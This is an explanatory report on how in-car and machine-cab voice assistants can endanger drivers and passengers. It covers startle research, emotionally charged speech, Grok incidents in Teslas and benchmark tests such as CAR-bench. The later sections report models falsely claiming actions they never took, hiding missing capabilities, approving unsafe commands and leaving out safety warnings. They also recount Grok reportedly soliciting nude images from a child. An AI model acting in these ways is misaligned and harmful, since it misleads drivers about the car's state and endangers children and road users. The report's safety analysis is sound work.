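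The result for surprise does not show that surprise is harmless. The analysis mainly compared pilots who had experienced the same event, and most of them found the failures surprising, so surprise varied little between them. When Chen and colleagues compared the eight flights, responses were slower on the more surprising ones, but these were often harder to fly as well. Chen and colleagues also suggest that the events may not have been puzzling enough to require much reframing.

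Other simulator experiments, which Gardini and colleagues summarise, found much larger effects when pilots had to recognise a problem and choose a response. In one led by Landman, 20 airline pilots had to recover from a stall, in which the wings lose lift. The share who met the criteria for a correct recovery fell from 75% when they expected the stall to 25% when they did not. In another, led by Martin, 18 pilots had to abandon a landing in bad weather. A loud bang and a fire bell made them start to do so about five seconds later on average, and badly affected about a third of them.

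### How long recovery takes

The startle reflex lasts 0.3 to 1.5 seconds, but regaining full control can take longer. Writers on aviation often give that range as the recovery time for movement, and 17 to 60 seconds as the recovery time for processing information. Both ranges appear in Thackray's review. In experiments where people had to keep a moving marker on target or trace a line, they did worst in the first one to three seconds after a loud noise, and one experiment still found some loss of accuracy after ten seconds.

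Half a minute is a better-supported upper limit for the second range than a full minute. The evidence for the range comes from tasks such as mental subtraction, which people did worse for 30 seconds after an unexpected horn, and matching symbols, which they did worse for 17 to 31 seconds after a noise. The 60-second figure seems to come from Thackray and Touchstone's radar experiment, which is weaker evidence. They counted wrong key presses over the whole first minute and found an average of 3.14 after the loud noise and 1.86 after the quiet one. This total can't show whether people were still making extra mistakes at the end of the minute. The students assigned to the loud noise had also made more mistakes in practice, 2.07 a minute against 1.36. That difference was not statistically significant, but it was more than half as large as the one after the noise.

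People also differ widely in how they react, which averages can hide. The two groups in the radar experiment took almost the same time on average to press their first key, 2.91 seconds after the loud noise and 2.84 after the quiet one. But the times varied much more after the loud noise, because some students looked dazed while others recovered almost immediately. In one of the experiments with a moving marker, the most affected third made nearly twice as many errors straight after the noise, while the least affected third hardly changed. When millions of people use a chatbot in their cars, a sound that does no harm to the average driver could still badly disrupt many of them.

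Surprise without startle seems to delay simple responses less. In experiments Thackray reviewed, people took at most 22% to 35% longer to respond to an unexpected signal than to an expected one. In one, drivers took 0.73 seconds to brake when they weren't expecting to and 0.54 seconds when they were. The people in these experiments already knew how to respond to the signal. The stall experiment suggests that working out what to do can take much longer.

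In the most reassuring test, researchers set off air bags without warning in front of 51 people, aged 19 to 74, who were driving real cars. The air bags made a noise like a gunshot. The drivers' heart rate and blood pressure changed markedly, and they turned the steering wheel by an average of 72 degrees, but this moved the front wheels by only 3 or 4 degrees. According to Thackray and Touchstone, all of them stayed in their lane. A chatbot is unlikely to produce anything as violent as an air bag, so a startle alone will probably not make most drivers lose control on a clear road. The test did not measure how well the drivers would have handled a pedestrian stepping out a few seconds later.

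### Sounds that make drivers faster

A startling sound can speed up a movement a person is already prepared to make. Graci, Griffith and colleagues (2019) investigated whether self-driving cars could use such a sound to get people to take over. Volunteers sat on a sled that jerked sideways like a swerving car and had to reach for the steering wheel. When a loud sound came just before the jerk, adults began lifting their hands after 161 milliseconds, compared with 216 without it. The sound did not help teenagers or people busy with another task.

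*The effect of a startle-based warning, age, sex, and secondary task* (2023), a fuller account by the same group, reports on 28 people who had to turn the wheel to a marked position. When a 105-decibel tone sounded a quarter of a second before the jerk, people lifted their hands 25 milliseconds sooner on average, and adults touched the wheel 35 milliseconds sooner. People who were texting did not reach the wheel any faster with the tone. Nobody finished turning the wheel significantly sooner, and in a real emergency the steering is what avoids the crash. The researchers didn't test a quieter tone, so part of the benefit may have come from having any advance signal.

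These volunteers knew which movement to make and were waiting to make it. A driver who hears a sudden noise from a chatbot has usually not prepared any movement, and may not need to make one. If the driver has prepared a movement, such as steering into the next lane, a loud noise might trigger it too early.

An alert can be useful without being that loud. In *Urgency Coding Validations*, a report for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Lewis, Eisert and colleagues (2017) tested unexpected sounds on a real motorway. Sixty people drove at about 60 mph (97 km/h), with no other traffic nearby, and read messages on a screen in the middle of the dashboard. As they read, the experimenter played a sound at about 70 decibels. A third of the drivers heard an urgent alarm, a third heard a signal about the state of the car, and the rest heard a notification like one for a new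 message.

None of the 60 people braked. Of those who heard the alarm, 85% looked up within 0.7 seconds, while the same share took 1.1 or 1.2 seconds with the other two sounds. They also slowed down slightly more, by an average of 0.7 mph. Neither difference was quite statistically significant in groups of this size. Six of the 20 people who heard the alarm volunteered that it had "startled", "scared" or otherwise affected them, compared with one of the other 40. Lewis and colleagues did not measure the startle reflex, so "startled" may just have meant surprised.

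The sounds were also ambiguous. Almost half of the people who said what they thought the two less urgent sounds meant took them for warnings. On an empty road, mistaking a message notification for a warning did no harm and got people to look up from the screen.

Expecting something can affect drivers even when it doesn't happen. Massironi, Petilli and colleagues (2025), in *Prepared for the expected but unready for the unexpected*, had 24 people drive in a simulator and brake whenever a red-and-white octagon appeared. In one session nothing else appeared. In the other two, distracting octagons, either plain pink or resembling the target turned upside down, appeared in two-thirds of the trials. The researchers compared only the trials in which the target appeared alone.

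Drivers responded in 1.02 seconds on average when they had no reason to expect distractors, 1.07 seconds when they had been seeing pink ones and 1.13 seconds when they had been seeing lookalikes. At the simulator's top speed of 80 km/h, a car travels about 2.4 metres in the extra 0.11 seconds. But drivers who expected distractors steered a little more steadily on winding stretches. Massironi and colleagues think that expecting distractors made people more cautious, which slowed their braking and improved their steering.

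This study tested the effect of waiting for distractions that didn't come, not the effect of surprise. If the same effect occurs with sound, a chatbot that often interrupts might slow a driver's braking slightly even while it is silent.

### What the delays mean on a motorway

A car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) covers 9 to 45 metres during a startle reflex, which lasts 0.3 to 1.5 seconds. It covers 510 metres in 17 seconds, the shortest recovery time for processing information.

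The car would have covered these distances anyway, and the driver is still in control of it. Someone who makes more subtraction mistakes for 17 seconds can still see brake lights and follow a bend. But they may be worse at decisions such as whether there is room to overtake, and they may have to make several in 510 metres.

The risk of a crash depends more on how much later the driver responds to a hazard. The drivers who weren't expecting to brake took about 0.2 seconds longer to respond, during which a car moving at 30 metres per second travels another 6 metres. That extra distance could turn a near miss into a collision, but only if a hazard appears while the driver is startled or surprised. Estimating how many crashes chatbots might cause would therefore also require knowing how often they startle or surprise people, and how often this happens when the driver needs to react.

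### Which chatbot outputs can startle or surprise

The experiments described above used bursts of noise, warning tones and cockpit failures, not chatbots, so applying their results to a talking assistant is an inference. The inference is fairly safe for the reflex, which depends mostly on the sound itself. It is less safe for surprise, which depends on what a person expects, because drivers may expect very different things from a chatbot than pilots do from their instruments.

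A chatbot might startle a driver with a burst of loud audio, for example by shouting a line in a story, playing a sound effect, or replying at full volume after the driver has turned up some quiet music. The noises that startled people in these experiments were mostly 100 decibels or louder, and the 67-decibel noise produced no visible startle. Between those levels, the effect probably depends largely on how suddenly the sound begins and how quiet the car is. Gardini and colleagues note that the strength of a startle also depends on the person's emotional state and stress. The same shout may therefore startle a driver more near the end of a ghost story than during a recipe.

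An unprompted voice at an ordinary volume will usually surprise a driver without startling them, although it might make some people jump in a silent car. The driver has to work out who is speaking and whether they need to do anything. If people can mistake a message notification for a warning, they might also briefly mistake an unexpected voice for one. Opening with the subject, such as "About your dentist appointment", would probably shorten the confusion. A driver who asked to hear a reminder at a certain place will be less surprised by it, but may have forgotten asking.

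A false "Brake now!" can do both if it is sudden and loud. At normal volume it is unlikely to set off the reflex, but it still signals a threat, and in Landman and colleagues' model a perceived threat can cause stress without any startle. It also names an action, which the sounds in the NHTSA test did not. A driver on a clear, straight road may look up, see nothing and ignore it. In fog, or just over the top of a hill, the driver can't check and may reasonably brake hard, giving the car behind little time to stop. If the driver was already about to brake, a shouted instruction might make them brake faster, which would help if the warning were true. The startling tone had a similar effect on people reaching for the wheel.

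An odd remark at normal volume can surprise a driver but not startle them. The startle reflex begins within about a tenth of a second, before the driver has heard a full syllable, so the meaning of the words comes too late to cause it. Most drivers will probably dismiss a remark as a mistake if it isn't upsetting and has nothing to do with driving, such as "The penguins have accepted the offer" in the middle of a conversation about football. "That was the last exit before the ferry" is harder to dismiss on a drive that shouldn't involve a ferry. The driver has to decide whether the chatbot is wrong or they have taken the wrong road, and may start looking for signs or reaching for the map while still moving at full speed.

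## Offensive, frightening and upsetting speech

Whether a sound startles a driver depends mostly on how loud it is and how abruptly it begins. Words can also affect a driver through their meaning. If a voice says "cancer" and "pencil" at the same volume, and the driver expects neither, "cancer" is more likely to hold their attention. To test whether meaning alone changes how people drive, researchers have to keep the words as similar as they can in every other respect.

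Michelle Chan and Anthony Singhal, psychologists at the University of Alberta, ran three experiments on this question. Chan's doctoral thesis, *Brain and behavioural reflections of distracted driving associated with emotion processing* (2016), describes them in full. In each experiment, young adults drove along a simulated country road on a 22-inch screen, at 40 to 80 km/h, while single words appeared on billboards or came from loudspeakers. They pressed a button whenever a word belonged to a certain category, such as animals, so they had to pay some attention to every word. At the end, they took a surprise test of how many words they could recall.

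### Negative words, seen and heard

Thirty students took part in the first experiment, published in 2013. They made four drives of 4.4 km, one with no billboards and three with a billboard every 200 metres. One set of billboards had neutral words such as "clock", another negative words such as "killer" and "cancer", and the third positive words such as "joy". Each set also included four animal names.

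Drivers went more slowly past billboards with negative words than past those with neutral ones, and took longer to respond to an animal name when the words around it were negative. They also remembered more of the negative words than of the positive or neutral ones. The evidence on steering is weaker. Drivers kept to their lane less steadily with negative words than with neutral ones, but the four drives did not differ significantly overall. Drivers were also less steady with no billboards than with neutral ones, which would be unexpected if billboards were simply a distraction.

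Drivers have to look away from the road to read a billboard, so this experiment can't separate the effect of a word's meaning from the effect of a longer glance. The second experiment, from 2015, avoided this problem by using speech. Twenty-five people with an average age of 21 drove 3.6 km while a man's recorded voice read out a word every few seconds, at 70 to 85 decibels. On each of these drives they heard five animal names and 20 other words, and those 20 were all neutral, all negative or all positive. They also drove once in silence, and listened to similar lists without driving.

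People drove more slowly and wandered more in their lane when they heard negative words than when they heard neutral words, positive words or silence. The same voice read all the words, so the difference probably came from their meaning. *Negative Emotional Cues Send Drivers to Distraction*, from the Association for Psychological Science, gives the usual explanation that people quickly notice signs of danger in case they have to fight or flee.

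The slower speed may have been a sensible precaution by drivers who felt distracted, but the wandering is harder to see that way. The negative words did not delay people's responses, however. While driving, they took an average of 1.41 seconds to respond to an animal name among negative words and 1.50 seconds among neutral ones, whereas in the billboard experiment negative words had slowed responses.

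Scalp electrodes also recorded a smaller brain response to the words when people were driving than when they were only listening. Chan interprets this as a sign that driving took some attention away from the words. Drivers can apparently shut out part of what they hear, but in this experiment the words still affected their steering.

### Taboo words and steadier steering

In the third experiment, Chan, Madan and Singhal put swear words and sexual terms on the billboards (*The effects of taboo-related distraction on driving performance*, 2016). They tested 39 students but excluded nine who had driven outside the set limits or had technical problems. The other 30 each made five drives, one with each type of word (taboo, negative, positive and neutral) and one with no billboards. People in an earlier survey had rated how arousing the words were from 1 to 9. The taboo words averaged 5.0, the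 positive and negative ones 2.8 and the neutral ones 1.5.

People kept to their lane more steadily when billboards showed taboo words than when they showed neutral or positive words, or when there were no billboards. This went against the researchers' main prediction, that taboo words would make driving worse. People also pressed the button for the wrong word less often with taboo words, and responded to the right ones about as quickly as on the other drives. As the researchers expected, people remembered far more of the taboo words than of any others.

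The table compares each kind of word with neutral words in the same experiment.

| Words | Speed | Lane-keeping | Memory for the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, on billboards (2013) | Slower near the billboard | Less steady, on weak evidence | Better |
| Negative, heard (2015) | Slower | Less steady | Better |
| Negative, on billboards (2016) | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
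| Taboo, on billboards (2016) | No significant difference | Steadier | Better |

Negative words therefore had no consistent effect. One possible reason is that the negative words in the 2016 experiment were milder. They included "blister" and "chaos" and had an arousal rating of 2.8, compared with 6.5 for the 2013 list, although different people rated the two lists. If this is the reason, a chatbot's mildly gloomy remarks may not affect a driver while more disturbing ones do.

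Chan and colleagues suggest that steering was steadier because strong arousal narrows attention to whatever seems most important. A driver would then concentrate on the road ahead and take in less of everything else, such as buildings and oncoming traffic. Psychologists have held versions of this theory since the 1950s, and the team had mentioned before the experiment that narrowed attention might produce this result.

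The theory explains the steering results better than the memory results. If drivers were concentrating on the road ahead, it is odd that they remembered the taboo billboards so well. Perhaps each taboo word first drew a glance and then narrowed the driver's attention over the next stretch of road. Taboo words may also be memorable just because they are rare on billboards. Eye-tracking could help decide between these explanations, but the study did not include it.

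If the theory is right, the steadier drivers may have been in more danger. A driver concentrating hard on their lane may not notice a cyclist coming out of a side road. Pedestrians crossed the simulated road, but the researchers measured driving by speed, lane position and steering, not by how well people avoided the pedestrians. Chan cites a 2014 study by Jones, Chapman and Bailey in which emotional pictures made people worse at detecting road hazards than neutral pictures did. Similarly, phone calls slow drivers' reactions but have little effect on their lane-keeping.

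Chan also cites an experiment by Pêcher and others in which happy music slowed drivers down and made them drift more than sad or neutral music did, so a chatbot should not necessarily always be cheerful.

All three of Chan's experiments used lists of single words unrelated to the person hearing them. A driver can forget the word "cancer" within seconds, but not an email saying that their own biopsy found it. Real bad news may also have quite different effects. Single negative words tended to slow people down, but Chan cites a 2003 paper by Dula and Geller that links negative moods to speeding. Insults from a chatbot are somewhere in between, since they are about the driver but the driver may not take them seriously.

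### Whether a warning helps

Chan's taboo words were on billboards, so they can't show what happens when a driver hears swearing. *Warning—taboo words ahead! Avoiding attentional capture by spoken taboo distractors* (Rettie, Potter and colleagues, 2023) tested spoken words, though on people who were not driving. Fifty students watched eight digits appear one at a time, waited ten seconds and then had to put them in the right order. As the digits appeared, the students tried to ignore a synthetic voice reading words through headphones, always at 65 decibels.

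Compared with silence, neutral words reduced the share of digits that students placed correctly by about 6 percentage points, emotional but inoffensive words by about 11, and taboo words by about 14. Loudness can't explain these differences, because the volume never changed. How good or bad the words seemed can't alone explain the taboo words' extra effect, because people had rated the inoffensive emotional words as further from neutral.

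In a second experiment, Rettie and colleagues had 44 students hear and read the exact words that were about to play, in the same order, before half of the trials. After this warning, taboo words disrupted the students' memory no more than neutral words did. The warning did not reduce the disruption from neutral words, so speech still interfered with memory even when the students knew exactly what they would hear.

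A driver who chooses a rude persona for a chatbot has also been warned, but much more vaguely. They know that the chatbot will swear at them, but not when or in what words. This difference probably matters. In the first experiment, the same eight taboo words recurred in every taboo trial, and most of their extra effect occurred the first time. Rettie and colleagues contrast this with a 2017 study by Röer and others, who used new taboo words in each trial and found that the effect did not wear off. The people in that study must have realised fairly soon that more taboo words were coming, but this does not seem to have helped them.

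A driver who chooses a rude persona doesn't know which insults the chatbot will invent, so the situation is closer to Röer's experiment than to one where a warning lists every word. Choosing the persona probably makes the insults less surprising and less hurtful, but it is unlikely to stop them from distracting the driver. The students in the experiment were also trying to ignore the words, whereas someone who has turned on a rude persona for fun wants to hear what it will say next. The driver's choice also does nothing to prepare a passenger who didn't know about it.

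### Incidents in Teslas

Most publicly reported cases of offensive chatbot speech in cars involve Grok. Tesla owners can choose its personality, "ranging from Storyteller to Unhinged", according to the company's support page.

In *Tesla’s Grok is the best AI assistant I’ve ever used*, a review for the British car-buying site Carwow, Wiltshire (2026) counted 14 modes in the assistant. The Unhinged mode swore a great deal and threatened whatever subject Wiltshire suggested. The Sexy mode described sexual acts without encouragement, although its safeguards activated when the conversation turned darker. Wiltshire called the plain Assistant mode "genuinely useful".

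The most dangerous line in the review was a polite invitation to Wiltshire, at the start of meditation mode, to close their eyes. The review calls this "Not ideal advice at 70mph on the A1". A filter for swearing or sexual content would have let the line through. Wiltshire does not say whether the car was moving or anyone else was in it, and the review includes no comment from Tesla or xAI.

InsideEVs' *‘Ain’t No Way It Said That’* describes TikTok clips from the summer of 2025. In one, Grok wished that people who dislike Tesla would "choke on a bag of rusty spark plugs". InsideEVs suspected that the clips were staged or that somebody had modified the software, partly because Tesla's support page did not then mention an Unhinged mode. The page now does, which confirms that the mode exists but doesn't prove that the clips are genuine. InsideEVs asked the people who posted them for comment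 and reported no reply. The article does not say whether the cars were moving and includes no response from Tesla.

A Seattle driver called Christine posted a video of Grok mocking her after she backed her Tesla into a horse trailer. She had asked Grok to repeat an earlier reply that she described as "rude and uncalled for". BroBible's *‘Bro Completely Violated’* quotes Grok calling her a "trailer-banging crybaby" and offering to continue. She later told BroBible that Grok was in Unhinged mode, which she found hilarious but sometimes too vulgar. BroBible does not say whether the car was moving when she recorded the video or whether she had passengers. BroBible emailed Tesla but reports no answer.

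The insults in the video came after the collision, so they can't have caused it. But a driver who has just hit something may have to check whether anybody is hurt and move the car out of traffic. Christine could laugh about her collision with a horse trailer, but a driver who had hit a person would be in a very different state and might still have the same persona switched on.

In October 2025, the Canadian journalist Farah Nasser reported that Grok had told a child in her family's Tesla to send nude pictures. According to Daily Hive's *Canadian journalist calls out Grok AI chatbot for NSFW request*, Nasser was driving with her 12-year-old son, her 10-year-old daughter and her daughter's 10-year-old friend. The children were asking Grok whether Cristiano Ronaldo or Lionel Messi was the better footballer, and Nasser says the request came within minutes.

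Accounts differ on which child this was. OECD's *Tesla Grok AI Chatbot Solicits Nudes from 12-Year-Old in Toronto*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, says that it was the 12-year-old boy and that the settings showed explicit content as disabled. Nasser says in her own video that it was a 10-year-old. The video is the better source on this point because the OECD labels its entry's text as AI-generated.

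Nasser was driving, so she did not record the exchange. After parking in the garage and sending the children indoors, she filmed herself asking Grok what it had asked for earlier. "A nude, probably," it replied, and went on to make sexual remarks and jokes. The recording is good evidence that Grok would talk this way in the family's car, but much weaker evidence of what it had told the children, because a language model can give a plausible answer about a conversation it has no record of. When Wiltshire tested Grok five months later, it kept no memory from one session to the next.

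xAI answered Daily Hive's request for comment with the words "Legacy media lies". This does not explain what happened or say which part of Nasser's account was false. Daily Hive does not report that Nasser braked, swerved or had any other trouble driving.

The CNBC test ride of April 2026 is the only one of these cases in which an outside observer rode with a driver using Grok. The driver was Mike Nelson, a Model Y owner in the New York area. According to Digital Today's summary of CNBC's report, drivers became absorbed in conversation and did not watch the road enough, a particular concern when they are supervising Full Self-Driving. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called chatbot conversations unrelated to the road "a clear distraction".

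The summary also mentions a mode for adult conversation and says that Grok responds to anybody's voice, so a child in the back seat can talk to it. It does not connect the lapses of attention to anything offensive, and ordinary, interesting answers seem to have been enough to cause them. The summary includes no response from Tesla or xAI.

### What these reports can show

One well-documented case is enough to show that a product can produce a certain kind of reply. Tesla's own description, Wiltshire's review and the videos leave little doubt that Grok has sworn at people in cars and talked to them about sex. They can't show how often it does this without being asked, because people post the strangest replies and nobody outside the companies knows how many ordinary conversations there were. They also can't show whether the replies affected anyone's driving, because none of the reports includes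 measurements of speed, steering or reaction time.

No published report appears to attribute a crash to a chatbot's words, but this is only mildly reassuring because such a crash could go unrecognized. Police in the United States recorded distraction as a contributing factor in crashes that killed 3,208 people in 2024, though according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, there are no reliable estimates of how many crashes distracted drivers cause. Investigators who don't know that a chatbot was talking are unlikely to find out what it said. Drivers may be dead, may not remember, or may not want to admit that they were arguing with a chatbot.

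Tesla may not be able to tell them either. Tesla says on its support page that conversations with Grok stay anonymous to Tesla and are not linked to the owner or the vehicle. This protects drivers' privacy but makes it harder to match a crash to the reply that came just before it. xAI may have records in some cases, since drivers who sign in can save their history.

The closest comparison involves a human caller. Land Line's *Caught with his pants down* (2026) reports on a lawsuit, since dismissed, over a 2022 crash in Texas in which a trucker failed to stop at the scene of an earlier crash, where firefighters were helping two motorists. The case raised the question of who is responsible when a driver is having phone sex. Even if sexual conversation contributed to a crash like this, it would be hard to separate the effect of what the caller said from the effect of being on the phone at all.

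### Harm to a child and danger through the driver

A request for nude pictures may frighten or confuse a child, or make such requests seem normal, whether the child hears it in a moving car, in a parked car or at home. The OECD entry classes the harm in Toronto as psychological. Bad advice can also harm a child long after the journey. Education Week (2026) quotes Grok advising one user to get out of school by faking "wireless poisoning", and telling another, who had complained about their parents, to move out.

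The physical danger of such speech is that it distracts the driver. A driver who hears a chatbot ask their child for nude pictures may turn round, shout at the screen or look for the button that ends the conversation. For those few seconds, the children in the back and people outside the car are at risk of a crash.

Offensive speech from a chatbot can distract a driver or upset a child passenger, and either can happen without the other. A toddler may sleep through swearing that makes the driver miss a red light. A ten-year-old talking to a chatbot through headphones may hear something disturbing while the driver, unaware, carries on safely. Disabling rude and sexual personas while the car is moving would reduce the danger on the road, but a child could still hear the same words when the family stopped to charge the car.

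## Wrong answers and unwanted actions

A polite reply can still lead to a crash if it is wrong and the driver acts on it. Suppose a driver on a foggy night asks a chatbot about the lights. The chatbot might make a false statement about the car, such as "Your rear fog light comes on automatically." It might give unsafe advice, such as suggesting high beams, which reflect off the fog and dazzle the driver. It might claim to have switched on the fog light when it hasn't, or switch off the headlights without being asked.

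The driver can check a false statement against the manual, but advice that leaves out a warning may contain no false statement to check. If the chatbot falsely reports that it has switched on a light, the driver has no reason to reach for the switch. An unwanted action by the chatbot takes effect regardless of what the driver believes.

An unwanted action seems to have caused a crash in China on 25 February 2026. A driver told a Lynk & Co car to turn off its reading lights, but the voice system turned off the headlights and the car hit a guardrail, according to Caixin Global's *Smart Car That Mistakenly Turned Off Headlights Sparks Safety Debate* (2026). Global Times reports that the driver had tried and failed to switch the headlights back on. A Lynk & Co executive, Mu Jun, confirmed the fault the next day and apologised, according to Gasgoo's *Voice command mistakenly switches off headlights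 during night driving*. After a software update, drivers can turn off the headlights only by hand while the car is moving. InsideEVs' *A Software Glitched Turned Off The Lights, Then The Car Crashed* reports that owners of other brands tried similar commands and found that some of their cars might have the same weakness.

The voice system may not have used a language model, since a system with a fixed list of commands can also pick the wrong command for a phrase. But language models sometimes choose the wrong action too.

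### Tests on simulated cars

*CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026), by researchers at BMW and Augsburg University, tests how well language models run a car's functions. The simulated car has 58 tools, which are the things a model can request, such as reading the window positions or setting the fan speed. The model also has to follow 19 rules, one of which allows it to open the sunroof only if the sunshade is already open or opens at the same time. Another language model plays the driver and types requests from a script.

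CAR-bench has 100 ordinary tasks. In another 90, the researchers removed something the model needed, such as the tool that moves the sunshade, and the model passes only if it says it can't do what the driver wants. The remaining 50 tasks are ambiguous. For these, the model should first look for the missing detail in the car's data, such as the driver's saved preferences, and ask the driver only if that fails.

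The main score is the share of tasks that a model gets right in all three attempts. The table adds a newer model from CAR-bench's leaderboard and two models tested in *TRACE* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Two of the figures (64% and 67%) are calculated from averages in *TRACE*.

| Model | Ordinary tasks | Something missing | Ambiguous requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 57% | 31% | 22% |
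| GPT-5 | 66% | 60% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 48% | 46% |
| GLM-5.2 | 76% | 64% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67% | 74% | 39% |

Ambiguous requests remained the hardest for every model. Much of the problem is inconsistency. GPT-5 got 68% of the ambiguous tasks right in at least one of three attempts, but only 36% right in all three. So a driver who has seen the assistant handle a request correctly can't assume that it will do so again.

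A failed task isn't necessarily dangerous. GPT-5 failed one by setting the fan to level 1 without asking which level the driver wanted, and others by choosing the fastest route without offering alternatives. The simulated driver also made mistakes, which lowered GPT-5's scores over five attempts by 6 to 9 percentage points. But the test involved no speech, so no model could mishear. In *τ-Voice*, a benchmark of tasks unrelated to vehicles, GPT-5 completed 85% of tasks by text, while voice systems completed only 31% to 51%, even with clear audio. The voice systems ran on different models, so mishearing can't explain the whole gap.

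In July 2026, CAR-bench's organisers held a competition with 30 tasks that the entrants had not seen. GPT-5.6-Sol on its own got 50% of them right in all three attempts. Wu and colleagues won with 70%, using the same model and a library of written guidance from which it picked the relevant parts at each turn. They also report 94.5% for GPT-5.5 with this guidance, but on tasks they had used to refine the guidance, so the 70% is a better estimate of performance on new requests.

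Bouchekir, Safin and Bueno Momcilovic (2026), in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, used ordinary code to check what Claude Opus 4.8 was about to say and do. One check rejects a reply such as "I have closed all windows" if the model never requested that action. Their system scored 53%, one task more than GPT-5.6-Sol alone, and took 19 seconds per turn instead of 3. It did best when something was missing and worst on ambiguous requests. Code can check whether an assistant asked the driver a question, but not whether it should have. Stronger models released since July may well do better.

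Afroze, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Action*, tested whether models approve actions they shouldn't. They gave five models 202 commands, along with a policy and details of who was speaking, what the car was doing and which functions were available. The models chose from seven responses, such as carrying out the command, refusing it, asking for confirmation or leaving it to the driver's own controls. In 161 cases, carrying out the command immediately was wrong. For example, a driver who wants to turn off lane assist at motorway speed should have to do it by hand.

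GPT-4o and Gemini 3.6 Flash each wrongly approved two of the 161 commands, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview approved three. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, approved 22. The even smaller Llama 3.2 3B approved only six, but it refused 17 of the 41 commands it should have carried out. Afroze and colleagues gave every model an accurate transcript and told it who was speaking, which a real car can't always do. They conclude that separate software should check each action before the car carries it out.

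Omitted warnings are harder to count, because someone has to decide which warnings an answer needed. *DeepTest Tool Competition 2026* (Sorokin, Vasilev and Pasini, 2026) reports on a contest among four tools to find questions that make car-manual assistants leave out safety warnings. One of the assistants, from BMW, finds relevant passages in the manual and has a language model write an answer from them. With GPT-5-Chat as the model, it left out the warning for about 20% of the contest's baseline questions and for 22% to 38% of the questions from the competing tools.

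In one example, a driver asks how to turn on adaptive cruise control in bad weather, and the answer doesn't mention that the weather can interfere with the system. Real drivers would probably encounter fewer omissions, because the tools aimed their questions at subjects with warnings. Another language model judged the answers and was sometimes wrong.

### Why a chatbot claims to have done what it can't do

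In one CAR-bench task, the simulated driver asked for the sunroof to be opened about halfway. GPT-4.1 had no tool for moving the sunshade, but it opened the sunroof and replied, "The sunshade is now fully open." Kirmayr and colleagues found an outright false claim like this in about 40% of the GPT-4.1 failures they analysed in tasks where something the model needed was missing.

The model's statement about the sunshade and its request to move it are separate outputs. Nothing ensures that they agree unless the deployer adds a check like Bouchekir and colleagues'. The model can therefore make a false claim without any intention to deceive.

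Training can make such claims more likely. Kirmayr and colleagues, drawing on a 2025 paper by Kalai and others, argue that training rewards models more for plausible, complete-looking answers than for admitting failure. During part of training, people rate replies, and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Training therefore rewards a confident reply that leaves something out if the raters don't notice the omission.

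GPT-5 made fewer outright false claims, but in about 70% of its analysed failures in these tasks it hid the fact that something was missing. Wu and colleagues give a similar example from GPT-5.5. A simulated driver whose windows were fogging up asked for the front defroster. The rules required the fan to be at level 2, but it was at zero and the model had no tool for changing it. The model turned on the defroster anyway and said so without mentioning the fan. The reply was literally true, but a real driver might have waited for the windscreen to clear with little or no air reaching it.

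### Relying on an answer, and noticing that it is wrong

People tend to accept what an automated system tells them without looking for evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias. This is often reasonable. Someone who has had fifty correct answers about their car has little reason to check the next one, and checking every answer would defeat the purpose of asking. But a synthetic voice usually sounds just as confident when the answer is wrong. A more accurate chatbot will make fewer errors, but people will probably be less likely to catch the ones that remain.

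How quickly a driver notices a chatbot's error depends partly on whether anything else reveals it. A driver can see at once that the headlights have gone out, but could go a whole journey without noticing a false claim about the rear fog light, unless they look for a small symbol on the dashboard.

The faster a car is moving, the less time the driver has to correct a mistake. Noticing an unwanted action helps only if the driver can undo it, and the Lynk & Co driver couldn't. If the chatbot asks first, for example "Turn off the headlights?", the driver has a chance to stop the mistake, but a driver who is used to saying yes may do so without listening.

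A slow assistant can also act after the driver has stopped expecting it to. GPT-5 took about 23 seconds for each step in CAR-bench. In that time, a driver might give up, open the window by hand and forget the request, and the assistant might then move the window again.

### Assistants for machine operators

Bobcat, which makes small construction machines, sells a voice assistant with some of its loaders in the United States. According to the company's product page, *Jobsite Companion*, the operator holds down a button on the joystick and speaks, and the system responds aloud and on the display. It manages more than 50 functions, including drive modes, bucket levelling, work lights and auxiliary controls. It also explains fault codes and suggests troubleshooting steps. A Bobcat engineer quoted in Equipment World's *Watch Bobcat's New In-Cab AI* (2026) says it covers "pretty much anything"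 an operator could do with the buttons or the display.

Jobsite Companion seems narrower than a general chatbot, since every feature Bobcat advertises for it concerns the machine or the cost of the job. It listens only when the operator turns on the microphone, which should prevent it from acting on voices on the radio or shouts from outside.

Bobcat's assistant runs on the loader itself, without an internet connection, and Heavy Equipment Guide says it uses Bobcat's own large language model. Caterpillar demonstrated an assistant for a small excavator in January 2026. According to NVIDIA, which supplied the hardware, that assistant used Qwen3 4B, a model small enough to run without a link to a data centre. In Afroze and colleagues' test, the two small models did far worse than the large ones. This is a reason to test assistants that use small models, but it does not show that they fail, because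 the two models tested date from 2024 and a company can train a small model specially for one machine.

In Caterpillar's demonstration, the operator could tell the assistant to limit how high the excavator's boom would rise, to keep it away from overhead power lines, according to Fox Business' *Construction giant unveils AI to help prevent job site accidents*. If an assistant confirmed this limit without setting it, the operator could be in more danger than with no assistant, because they might watch the power lines less closely.

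Caterpillar is introducing its AI assistant on websites and in apps. Its *The Cat® AI Assistant™* suggests asking the assistant for a step-by-step guide to fixing a low oil pressure fault. Caterpillar's *Coming Soon* describes plans for a version in the cab that would coach inexperienced operators and adjust machine settings. *The Cat® AI Assistant™* gives no date for that version.

There is little evidence on how well these assistants work. Bobcat and Caterpillar describe features but give no error rates, and none of the vehicle tests described above includes a loader, an excavator or a factory machine.

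### A jammed conveyor

Suppose a carton has jammed a conveyor in a packaging plant. A technician asks a chatbot how to clear it and hears, "Press stop, open the side guard and pull the carton out from between the rollers. Then close the guard and restart." Each step is necessary, but the answer leaves out isolating the power supply.

The stop button usually halts the conveyor without disconnecting it from its power supply. To isolate the conveyor, the technician switches off the supply, locks the switch so that nobody else can turn it on, releases any stored energy such as compressed air, and presses start to check that nothing moves. Without these steps, a colleague at the far end might see a stopped line and restart it while the technician's hand is between the rollers. The conveyor might also move by itself when the carton comes free, because the jam was holding back a stretched belt or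 because a sensor registers that the path is clear.

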